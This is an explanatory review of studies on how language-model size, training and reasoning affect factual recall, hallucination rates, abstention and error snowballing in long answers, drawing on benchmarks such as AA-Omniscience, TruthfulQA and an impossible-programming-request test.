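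Two random directions in a space with *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that a network's prediction loss depends mainly on the squares of these overlaps when it stores many more features than it has dimensions. A larger model has more dimensions, so there is less interference between the features it stores. Frequent mentions of a fact in the training text strengthen its signal. The model recalls the fact if this signal is stronger than the interference, so recall depends on the ratio between them. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, which is why size and frequency appear as separate terms in the formula.

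The S-shaped curve has three parts, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. At the floor, models fill in a template. SourceVerify confirmed only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. The model gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with a different year each time. The first authors in Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

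Extra parameters help most on the steep part of the curve. For a topic with 10,000 papers, the formula predicts a rise from 0.03 to 0.13 between 1 and 10 billion parameters, but from 0.27 to 0.62 between 40 and 400 billion. The mix of errors also changes with size. Of the references produced by Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, 30% were fully verified and 42% were unverified. The figures were 63% and 18% at 70 billion parameters, and 72% and 13% at 405 billion. The remaining references were often real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year or a co-author. These may be harder for a reader to catch than an invented paper, because a quick search finds the title.

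Gains level off among the highest-scoring models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, so the others had probably not hit a hard limit. False statements only partly explain why scores fall below 1. Opus 4.6 had an authenticity score of 0.92, and much of the rest of its shortfall came from references that were only partly relevant.

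An average can hide large differences between topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on school dropout, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the range of the data. The task may be unusually hard on this topic, because ten relevant references would be almost a third of the 32 papers in the index. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval instead of a larger model for topics this rare.

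### How far to trust the formula

The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across 384 combinations of model and topic (*R*² = 0.60). Size alone explains 42%, and the number of papers adds another 18%. Much of the remaining 40% probably comes from differences in training. Smith and colleagues say that models of equal size differ by up to 0.23, but their results show a gap of 0.27 between Llama 3.1 8B (0.32) and Qwen3 8B (0.05). Newer models are not always better. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, lower than the older Llama 3.1 70B at 0.61.

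A straight line in the same two logarithms explains 57% of the variation, almost as much as the S-shaped curve, so the data also don't show that the curve is the right formula. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their theory motivates the curve but doesn't prove it, and that they can't test the theory's assumptions about signal and interference separately. The evidence that recall improves with size is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. They also tested only references in English and could not inspect any of the models' training text.

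The prompt required ten references and allowed no commentary, so a model that could recall only three, for example, had almost no way to indicate this. Its score combines the references it recalled with those it made up to complete the list. The models also selected which papers to list, probably the ones they recalled best, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that a model can recall 62% of the literature. A test that allows abstention can rank models differently. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to have higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but not always a higher net score.

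### Recall of single facts

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a larger study with short questions, also found that accuracy rises with model size. Li gave models 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or faulty. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and size explained 91% of the variation. The gain was about 30 points in the middle tier but only 2 in the most obscure one.

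Models of the same size released between 2023 and mid-2026 recalled about the same number of facts, regardless of age, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Better training methods can apparently make a small model reason better, but they have not let it remember noticeably more. Li found that in some mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the number in use. Smith and colleagues also found that total size predicts recall in such models. This makes sense if the facts are spread across the whole network.

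Li's choice of questions exaggerates the link with size. Li used six reference models of increasing size to set the tiers, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. On SimpleQA, which involved no such selection, size still explained 90% of the variation, but only ten models had published scores. Li's scoring also counts "I don't know" as a failure to recall, so it underestimates how much models that often abstain can recall.

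Li's results also show that a fact's rarity depends more on the fact itself than on its subject. For the most prominent institutions and landmarks, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, but few mention when it opened. Models are also prone to confabulating years because any plausible four-digit number looks like an answer. They gave wrong answers to as many as 37–47% of questions about years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals.

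### Facts that are stored but not recalled

All these tests record a failure of recall whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but fails to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, the model had to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

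In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their failures involved facts they had stored but could not recall. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without reasoning first. The four-question standard is strict, and a more lenient one would give a smaller gap between storage and recall.

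These results count against the prediction by Mallen and colleagues, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. The gap in recall was much larger. Without reasoning, the model could recall 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. The signal-and-interference account could explain why the gap was larger for recall, because the original passage gives the model much more information than a short question does.

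In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. It helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. For facts that were not stored, it succeeded in at most 20% of cases. Calderon and colleagues conclude that better access to stored facts may now improve accuracy more than further growth in size. That is plausible for facts in Wikipedia, because the best models are missing only 2–5% of them. It is less certain for facts that appear in only one or two documents, which they did not test.

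## Whether larger models are better at admitting ignorance

A model that recalls more facts has fewer questions it can't answer, but it may still guess on all of them. In the earlier example, two models could answer 40 and 80 of 100 questions, and each made up answers to half of the rest. Suppose the larger model instead made up answers to all 20 of its remaining questions. It would still give fewer false answers than the smaller model (20 compared with 30), but its hallucination rate would be 100%, compared with the smaller model's 50%, and its users would get no warning when a question was beyond its knowledge.

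### TruthfulQA

Early evidence suggested that larger models were less truthful. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that it can help. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

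Lin and colleagues explained this as imitation. A larger model predicts its training text better, including the myths in it. On ordinary trivia questions written in the same form, larger models did better than smaller ones.

Two features of TruthfulQA also put large models at a disadvantage. The scoring counted any reply without a false claim as truthful, including "I have no comment", so small models gained from replies that were vague or irrelevant. Lin and colleagues also tested many of their draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped most of those it answered correctly. TruthfulQA is therefore better evidence about inherited misconceptions than about confabulation, where a model has no answer to copy.

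The trend did not last. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives TruthfulQA results for GPT-4 before and after post-training. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the post-trained version did much better. Most of the improvement on these questions came from post-training, and size neither helped nor hurt much.

### Why a small model may find its limits more easily

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. For example, a model that knows no Māori can answer every question in Māori with "I don't know", while one that knows some has to work out how confident it should be on each question.

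The first model needs only one rule for the whole subject, while the second has to judge each question separately, and many of the questions will fall close to its knowledge boundary. Everything about such a question may look familiar except the answer, as with the opening year of the famous bridge.

This makes abstaining easier for a small model but does not ensure that it abstains. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, an article on the first AA-Omniscience results, reports that the smallest of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did poorly on both knowledge and reliability.

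### Size and guessing on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing separately. The Decoder reported that, from the start, accuracy correlated strongly with model size, but hallucination rate showed no correlation with it. Two Nvidia models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than much larger competitors. According to Jackson and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

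Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in those results, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers. Haiku gave about 22, which is still more than the 16 it answered correctly without tools. Jackson and colleagues suggest using models like Haiku together with search tools, since a model that abstains can pass the question on.

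The table follows the most accurate model on the leaderboard from the test's launch to December 2026. In the first two rows, the share of wrong answers comes from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. In the last three, both that share and the hallucination rate come from the published accuracy and net score.

| Date | Most accurate model | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
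|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | Grok 4 | 39% | just above 0 | 39% | 64% |
| Late November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 13 | 41% | 88% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| December 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Most of the decline in wrong answers came from knowing more. Wrong answers fell by 17 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.1, which answered the same questions. If Fable 5.1 had guessed as readily as Gemini 3 Pro, its greater knowledge would still have cut wrong answers by about 12 points. If the change in guessing is counted first, greater knowledge accounts for 10 points. Every model in the table still gave a wrong answer, rather than admitting ignorance, on more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

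The most accurate model did not always have the best net score. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 26, both ahead of GPT-5.5. In September, GPT-6 Astra was one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

The last row uses the new question set, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The change probably did not raise Fable 5.2's score, because Artificial Analysis says that most models score lower on v1.1. Scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models, so models do not seem to have gained from seeing the published questions in training.

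Changes in grading add some further uncertainty. The original grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for v1.1. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also updated the grading of several tests, including this one, which raised scores slightly. Neither change is likely to explain a difference as large as 41% versus 12% wrong answers.

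### How very different models reach low rates

Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on v1.1, but its hallucination rate is far from the lowest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both about 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, at 8%. On the old question set, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%.

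These results are compatible because the hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. The next table uses assumed accuracies for the Gemini model and the small model to show how the measures combine.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
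| Gemini 4 Argon, if 60% accurate | 60 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 4% | 58 |
| LFM3-1.7B, if 5% accurate | 5 | 7.6 | 87.4 | 8% | −3 |

On these assumptions, the small model's rate is one-seventh of Fable's, but it is almost useless as a source of facts because it abstains on nearly every question, much as the model without any Māori could. Most of its few answers are wrong, so its low rate does not show that it can tell which questions it can answer correctly.

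The two Gemini models know a great deal and still abstain. Their accuracy can be at most about 66%, judging by the leaderboard. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate and 67% accuracy would score almost 66 and displace one of them. Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least 13 more correct answers per 100 questions than either Gemini model, and at least 7 or so more wrong ones.

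The choice between Fable and Argon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which favours Fable. If each wrong answer cancelled two right ones, Fable would score 55, and Argon would score about 57 at the assumed accuracy of 60%.

Fable's rate of 57% is an estimate, calculated from published accuracy and net scores that are rounded to whole numbers. The unrounded values could give anything from 51% to 63%. The rate also covers only the 21% of questions that Fable failed to answer correctly, which are likely to be among the hardest in the set. A smaller model's rate covers many easier questions as well.

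### Different rates in related models

Google's models give the clearest evidence that training can change how often a model guesses without changing how many facts it stores. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55%. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 49%, calculated from its net score of 33, which implies that it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Google does not publish the models' sizes, but their similar accuracy suggests that they stored about the same number of facts. The newer model declined to answer many of the questions on which the older one would have guessed.

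Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller, faster and cheaper model from the same company, was no better at admitting ignorance. Its rate was 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

The hallucination rate can also rise from one release to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it ranked first on Artificial Analysis' general index of model ability. Its hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus model's, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model, likewise reports that it abstained less often than Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a net score 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes most of this gain to knowledge and only a little to less guessing.

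A higher hallucination rate does not always mean more false answers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it gave false answers to 20 of the 50 questions it did not get right. If its successor correctly answers 10 of the questions on which it abstained, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 50% (20 of 40) with the same number of false answers. Comparisons between releases should therefore include the share of all questions answered wrongly. The published figures for Opus 5 are not enough to determine that share.

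These comparisons show that the rate can nearly halve or rise by 14 points without a matching change in knowledge or general ability. They do not identify which part of training is responsible, because all of them are between finished products and developers rarely disclose what they changed.

### Programming requests that cannot be met

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested the slightly different question of whether a model notices that a request has no valid answer. They wrote 270 programming requests that no one can fulfil. Some ask for something theoretically impossible, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others name software that sounds real but does not exist. The right response is to point out the problem. They also included 91 close copies that can be fulfilled, to catch models that refuse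 too much.

They gave these requests to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the 6,137 responses, using notes that explained why each impossible request could not be met. Its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample. A response counted as a hallucination if it supplied code or claims based on something that does not exist or cannot work. Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused only 31%. The table gives the share of hallucinated responses by model size.

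| Type of request | 6.7–7 billion parameters (4 models) | 14–32 billion (8 models) | 80–671 billion (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All impossible requests | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Ruled out by theory or contradictory | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Plausible software that does not exist | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The large drop, from 0.84 to 0.32, occurred only on requests that were theoretically impossible or self-contradictory. Invented software packages (packages are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries) remained a problem at every model size. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, made up details for all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For dotenv-vault-lite, it supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on the same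 request. Such mistakes can be dangerous because an attacker can register a made-up name and wait for programmers to install the attacker's code.

The difference between the two kinds of request fits the account of singletons and rare facts. Many textbooks and web pages state the famous impossibility results, so a larger model is more likely to have learned them. Hardly any text states that a particular package does not exist. The model would have to infer this from never having seen the name, which is weak evidence if it has also never seen, or has forgotten, many real packages.

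Models did much better when the name itself looked wrong. They treated misspelled package names as real only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript packages and 63% for fictional Python packages. Requests framed as examples for internal documentation led to hallucinations more often (64%) than those that began by saying the user was learning the language (43%). Each request appeared in only one wording, so part of this gap may come from other differences between the requests.

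The evidence on size within single model families is mixed. Dasu and colleagues regard the two gpt-oss models as their cleanest comparison, because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The 117-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 21-billion-parameter one on theory (0.26 against 0.30), but no better on nonexistent software (0.80 against 0.79). In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, however, the hallucination rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion.

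The size groups also differ in release date and numerical precision. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The models with up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits, which may have lowered their performance, while the larger ones ran at full precision. Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model in the middle group, hallucinated on 29% of requests, a lower rate than three of the five largest models. The study included no closed commercial models, so its 85% figure for invented packages should not be applied to systems such as Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

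Some responses warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but included the code anyway. Such warnings appeared in only 4% of hallucinated responses from the two oldest models, CodeLlama and CodeGemma, and in 29% of those from the three models that hallucinated least. The models wrongly refused just one of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled, so they were not uniformly overcautious or undercautious. Part of the problem, then, is that models do not respond suitably to doubts they have already expressed.

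### Whether longer reasoning helps

Early results on whether reasoning models catch their own guesses were discouraging. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for its predecessor o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The smaller o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 48%, which OpenAI attributed partly to its knowing less about the world.

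o1 was itself a reasoning model, so the comparison with o3 does not isolate the effect of reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came closer by comparing reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training. It used 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger size made little difference. Some models mentioned the missing information in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, much like the programming models that wrote code after a warning.

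In a similar comparison from the code study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which has no reasoning training, did so on 37%. But Qwen2.5-Coder had much more training on code, which may explain part of the difference.

Newer results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models abstain less. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, though both are reasoning models. A reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, at 17%. Gemini 4 Argon reached its 4% rate at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) names fewer hallucinations as one of two main reasons for the model's gains on the general index.

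In the code study, a reasoning model, MiniMax-M3, had the best result, hallucinating on 23% of the impossible requests. It was also the only model that did substantially better on nonexistent software, with a rate of 31%. On 28 of 361 requests, including 8 that could be fulfilled, its long deliberation used up the entire allowance of 16,384 tokens before it reached an answer. Dasu and colleagues reran those 28 with eight times the allowance, and five still produced no answer.

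More reasoning time has had little effect on Fable 5.2's hallucination rate. At the high, extra-high and maximum settings, its accuracy is 77%, 78% and 79%, and its net score is 64, 65 and 67. These figures imply hallucination rates of 57%, 59% and 57%, which differ by less than the rounding error. Extra reasoning produced a few more correct answers, which is consistent with reasoning helping a model recall stored facts, but it did not make the model noticeably more likely to abstain on the remaining questions.

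For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning may even have increased guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked the model's high setting first on AA-Omniscience in October, before the release of Fable 5.2. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026), published the same day, reported that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon. On the December leaderboard, Carbon's medium setting has a rate of 4%. The high setting is not among the three lowest rates, which go up to 8%, so its rate is at least 8% if the leaderboard still includes it.

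## How one false statement leads to others in long answers

Most of the tests so far ask for a single fact, such as a date. A biography contains dozens of statements, and the model generates each one from all the text before it, including its own earlier statements. If the model guesses that someone trained as a lawyer, that statement becomes part of its input with nothing to mark it as a guess, and a law school and a first case become likely continuations.

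Long answers would contain more errors even if one error did not lead to others. If each statement has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 50 statements has a 61% chance of being entirely true (0.99<sup>50</sup> = 0.61). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a related formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without error, which is 69 steps at 99%. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, whereas "snowballing" is the claim that one error makes later errors more likely.

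### The first snowballing experiments

The term "snowballing" comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of replies. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, too little to test whether a large number is prime, so the first word was often a guess. GPT-4 was wrong on 83% of the questions and ChatGPT on 60%.

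Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that the prime number 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these claims.

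Zhang and colleagues designed the questions to provoke the effect (every number in the first set was prime, for example), so the error rates are a poor measure of general ability. The right reply to most of the follow-up questions was "No", and the paper reports no comparison with true claims, so a model that tends to say "No" would seem to recognise its errors.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering and cut the error rate to 4% for GPT-4 and 9% for ChatGPT. But it did not stop one error from leading to others. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained a claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately.

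### Error rates at the start and end of an answer

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in ordinary long answers and concluded that bigger models are less reliable. Eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, wrote biographies (from the FActScore test), answers on a wide range of topics (LongFact++) and descriptions of things that real chatbot users had asked about (WildHallucinations). Claude split each answer into claims and checked them against web pages. A statistical model then estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of an answer.

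The table gives the results for Qwen3 on two of the tests. The end rates are calculated from the published start rates and relative rises.

| Parameters | Biographies: start | End | Relative rise | Wide-ranging topics: start | End | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97% | 99% | 2% | 63% | 72% | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 90% | 95% | 6% | 38% | 57% | 49% |
| 4 billion | 67% | 92% | 39% | 27% | 49% | 87% |
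| 8 billion | 42% | 69% | 63% | 21% | 42% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 16% | 36% | 127% | 19% | 34% | 82% |
| 32 billion | 14% | 45% | 230% | 11% | 28% | 153% |

In biographies, the largest model's error rate more than triples, while the smallest model's hardly changes. The smallest model starts at 97%, so its error rate can rise by at most 3% in relative terms. Chakrabarti reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with size. That figure compares the 230% rise in the last row with the 6% rise for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which could not have exceeded 11%.

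The 32-billion-parameter model is far more accurate than the smallest one at both the start and the end of a long answer. Even its last claims are less than half as likely to be unsupported as the small model's first ones. But its error rate rises by a larger factor over the course of the answer, so a reader who judges the whole answer by its opening will be more misled by the larger model.

Odds are a fairer measure of decay because they have no upper limit. In biographies, the odds of a claim being unsupported (the ratio of unsupported to supported claims) grew about sixfold from start to end for the 4-billion-parameter model and about fivefold for the 32-billion one. On wide-ranging topics, they grew 2.7-fold and 3.1-fold, respectively. The smallest Qwen3 model had a smaller increase on both tests, but the increase shows no clear trend with size from 4 billion parameters upwards. The two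 OLMo models give opposite results on the two tests.

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did slightly worse overall than the 14-billion one on two of the three tests. In biographies, for instance, 65% of its claims had support, compared with 67% for the smaller model. These tests had only 64 and 48 topics, so differences this small may be due to chance.

### Running out of facts

The error rate may rise over a long answer either because early errors cause later ones or because the model states the best-known facts first and has only obscure ones left. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations on GPT-4o, using biographies of 183 people. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones.

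Zhao and colleagues then planted errors in the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell by only 0.5 percentage points, and over the whole continuation it rose slightly. Changing the topic had a larger effect. Accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher when the model wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on one. They conclude that accuracy declines in long answers mainly because the model runs out of well-known facts.

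The planted errors were mild, however. A wrong birth date affects little else in a biography, whereas a wrong profession would affect most of it. The experiment shows that errors don't spread to everything that follows, but it is a weak test of whether they spread when later statements depend on them.

Chakrabarti measured how often one unsupported claim directly follows another, using the four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The main figures cover only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics the model knew nothing about. For the smallest model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 80% of those that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%, a ratio of 1.71.

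The rise in the ratio from 1.08 to 1.71 has the same problem as the relative rises in the table. The smallest model's base rate was 74%, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The two rates differ by 20 or 21 points for each of the three larger models, so the difference does not grow with size among them. Errors would also cluster if neighbouring claims covered the same little-known part of a person's life, even if no error caused another.

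### Bias and decoding risk

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a larger model, called the oracle. For each possible token *x*, the disagreement is

*δ*(*x*) = ln *p*<sub>model</sub>(*x*) − ln *p*<sub>oracle</sub>(*x*)

*δ* is positive when the model assigns a token a higher probability than the oracle does. The bias is the average of *δ*, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and the decoding risk is the variance of *δ* under the same weights. The weighted average of *δ*² therefore equals bias² + risk.

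For example, suppose a model is about to write a birth year and gives 1942 and 1943 a probability of 50% each.

| Oracle's probabilities | *δ* for 1942 | *δ* for 1943 | Bias² | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942: 80%, 1943: 20% | −0.47 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 1942: 25%, 1943: 25%, 1950: 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0 |

In the first row, the result depends on which year the model samples. Half the time it will write 1943, to which the oracle gives a low probability. In the second row, the result is the same for either year, because the model overrates both equally and leaves out the year the oracle rates most likely. The model's own probabilities are 50–50 in both rows, so they don't distinguish the two cases. Both quantities measure disagreement with the oracle rather than falsehood, since the oracle is a larger language model and may also be wrong.

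Once the model has picked 1943, the year stays in the text and later tokens have to fit it. Chakrabarti found that the model's uncertainty jumped at the start of a fabrication and fell halfway back within one token, while the risk of fabrication took three to five tokens to fall that far. Chakrabarti argues that this lingering risk leads to the next fabrication, when the model's probabilities no longer show much doubt. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was also a weaker warning sign of follow-on fabrications than of the first.

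The lingering effect is small, though. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the standard deviation of *δ* was 0.75 before a fabrication, peaked at 1.51 and settled at 0.82. Risk's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion because bias shrank faster than risk did, not because risk grew in absolute terms.

An intervention provides stronger evidence. Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Whenever a model gave far too little probability to the oracle's preferred token, the software adjusted the model's probabilities for the next few tokens to reduce the variance of *δ* without changing its average. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%, for example from 35% to 13% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Raising the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so changing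 the probabilities was not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

These models could evidently have written more accurate answers, since their weights did not change. But the oracle identified which tokens to avoid, and anyone able to run it could ask it the question directly. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes the results as a ceiling on what such a method could achieve.

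The adjustment acted on 16 to 48 tokens in a typical answer, so it may have prevented many separate bad guesses without breaking any chain between them. In a narrower test, changing only the words between one unsupported claim and the next prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications. But the test included only pairs whose second claim was unsupported, so some of those claims would have come out true if the model had tried again. In the 8-billion-parameter model, half of the claims after a fabrication are supported even without the adjustment, which prevented only 33–39% of the second fabrications. The evidence that one fabrication causes the next is therefore weaker than the evidence that a model's choice of tokens affects how many fabrications it produces.

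### False statements in the prompt

False statements can also enter a model's input from a user, a document or another model. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests their effect with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. GPT-4o wrote a true premise and several false ones for each question. One question asks which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, and one of its false premises is that more branched alcohols boil at higher temperatures. All 18 models were less accurate with false premises than with true ones, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, 16.9 points, from 61.6% to 44.7%.

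Stronger models generally lost more points, but they also started with higher accuracy. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving the share of starting accuracy that each model kept.

| Model | Accuracy with true premise | With false premise | Drop in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 85% |
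| Qwen3 8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 95% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 85% |
| GLM-4 9B | 32.3% | 22.4% | 9.9 | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5% | 48.3% | 7.2 | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 73% |

The higher starting point explains the whole pattern in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in Qwen3 or Llama 3.1, where the larger models kept a smaller share. It also can't fully explain GPT-5.2's result, because GPT-5.2 ended up below the older GPT-4o mini. Weak models can be just as fragile, since GLM-4 9B kept the smallest share.

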